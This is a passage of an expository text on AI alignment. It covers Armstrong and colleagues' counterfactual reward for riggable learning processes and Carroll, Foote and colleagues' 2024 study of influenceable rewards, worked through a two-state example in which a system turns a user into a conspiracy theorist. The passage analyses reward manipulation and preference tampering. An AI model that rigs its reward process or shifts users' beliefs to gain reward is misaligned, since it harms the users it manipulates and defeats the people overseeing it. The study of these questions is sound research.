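The counterfactual agent uses a repair that works for any learning process. Its reward is the one the process would have produced under a fixed default policy, which on the grid is to walk straight to the mother. The agent can learn what this reward is but can't change it. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to an instruction to pursue the goal that someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that reveals nothing about what the message would otherwise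 have been. The designer must specify the default policy and the questions in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to correct mistakes along the way therefore has to accept some risk of manipulation.

Sometimes no fact settles which reward is correct. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain content. Bob originally assigns a reward of −100 to being shown this content, but once influenced he assigns it 100. If the system stops showing it to him, he returns to his original views.

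These are the dynamics of the two-state example, with Bob's original views as state 1 and his influenced views as state 2. Policy M always influences him, and policy S never does. With γ = 0.9, M has the occupancy measure (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0). If Bob's views at each moment count, M's return is −10 + 90 = 80. If only his original views count, its return is −100. If inaction in state 1 is worth 0, S returns 0 either way. Both ways of judging are Markov rewards on the enlarged MDP's single polytope, but M is better under the first and S is better under the second.

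Judging by the original views would have a system keep feeding conspiracy theories to someone who already believed them when it started. Carroll and colleagues add that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence seems welcome, so the MDP alone can't determine whose judgement should count. They compared eight ways of deciding, and each either encouraged some undesirable influence or was so risk-averse that in many settings it would have the system do nothing.
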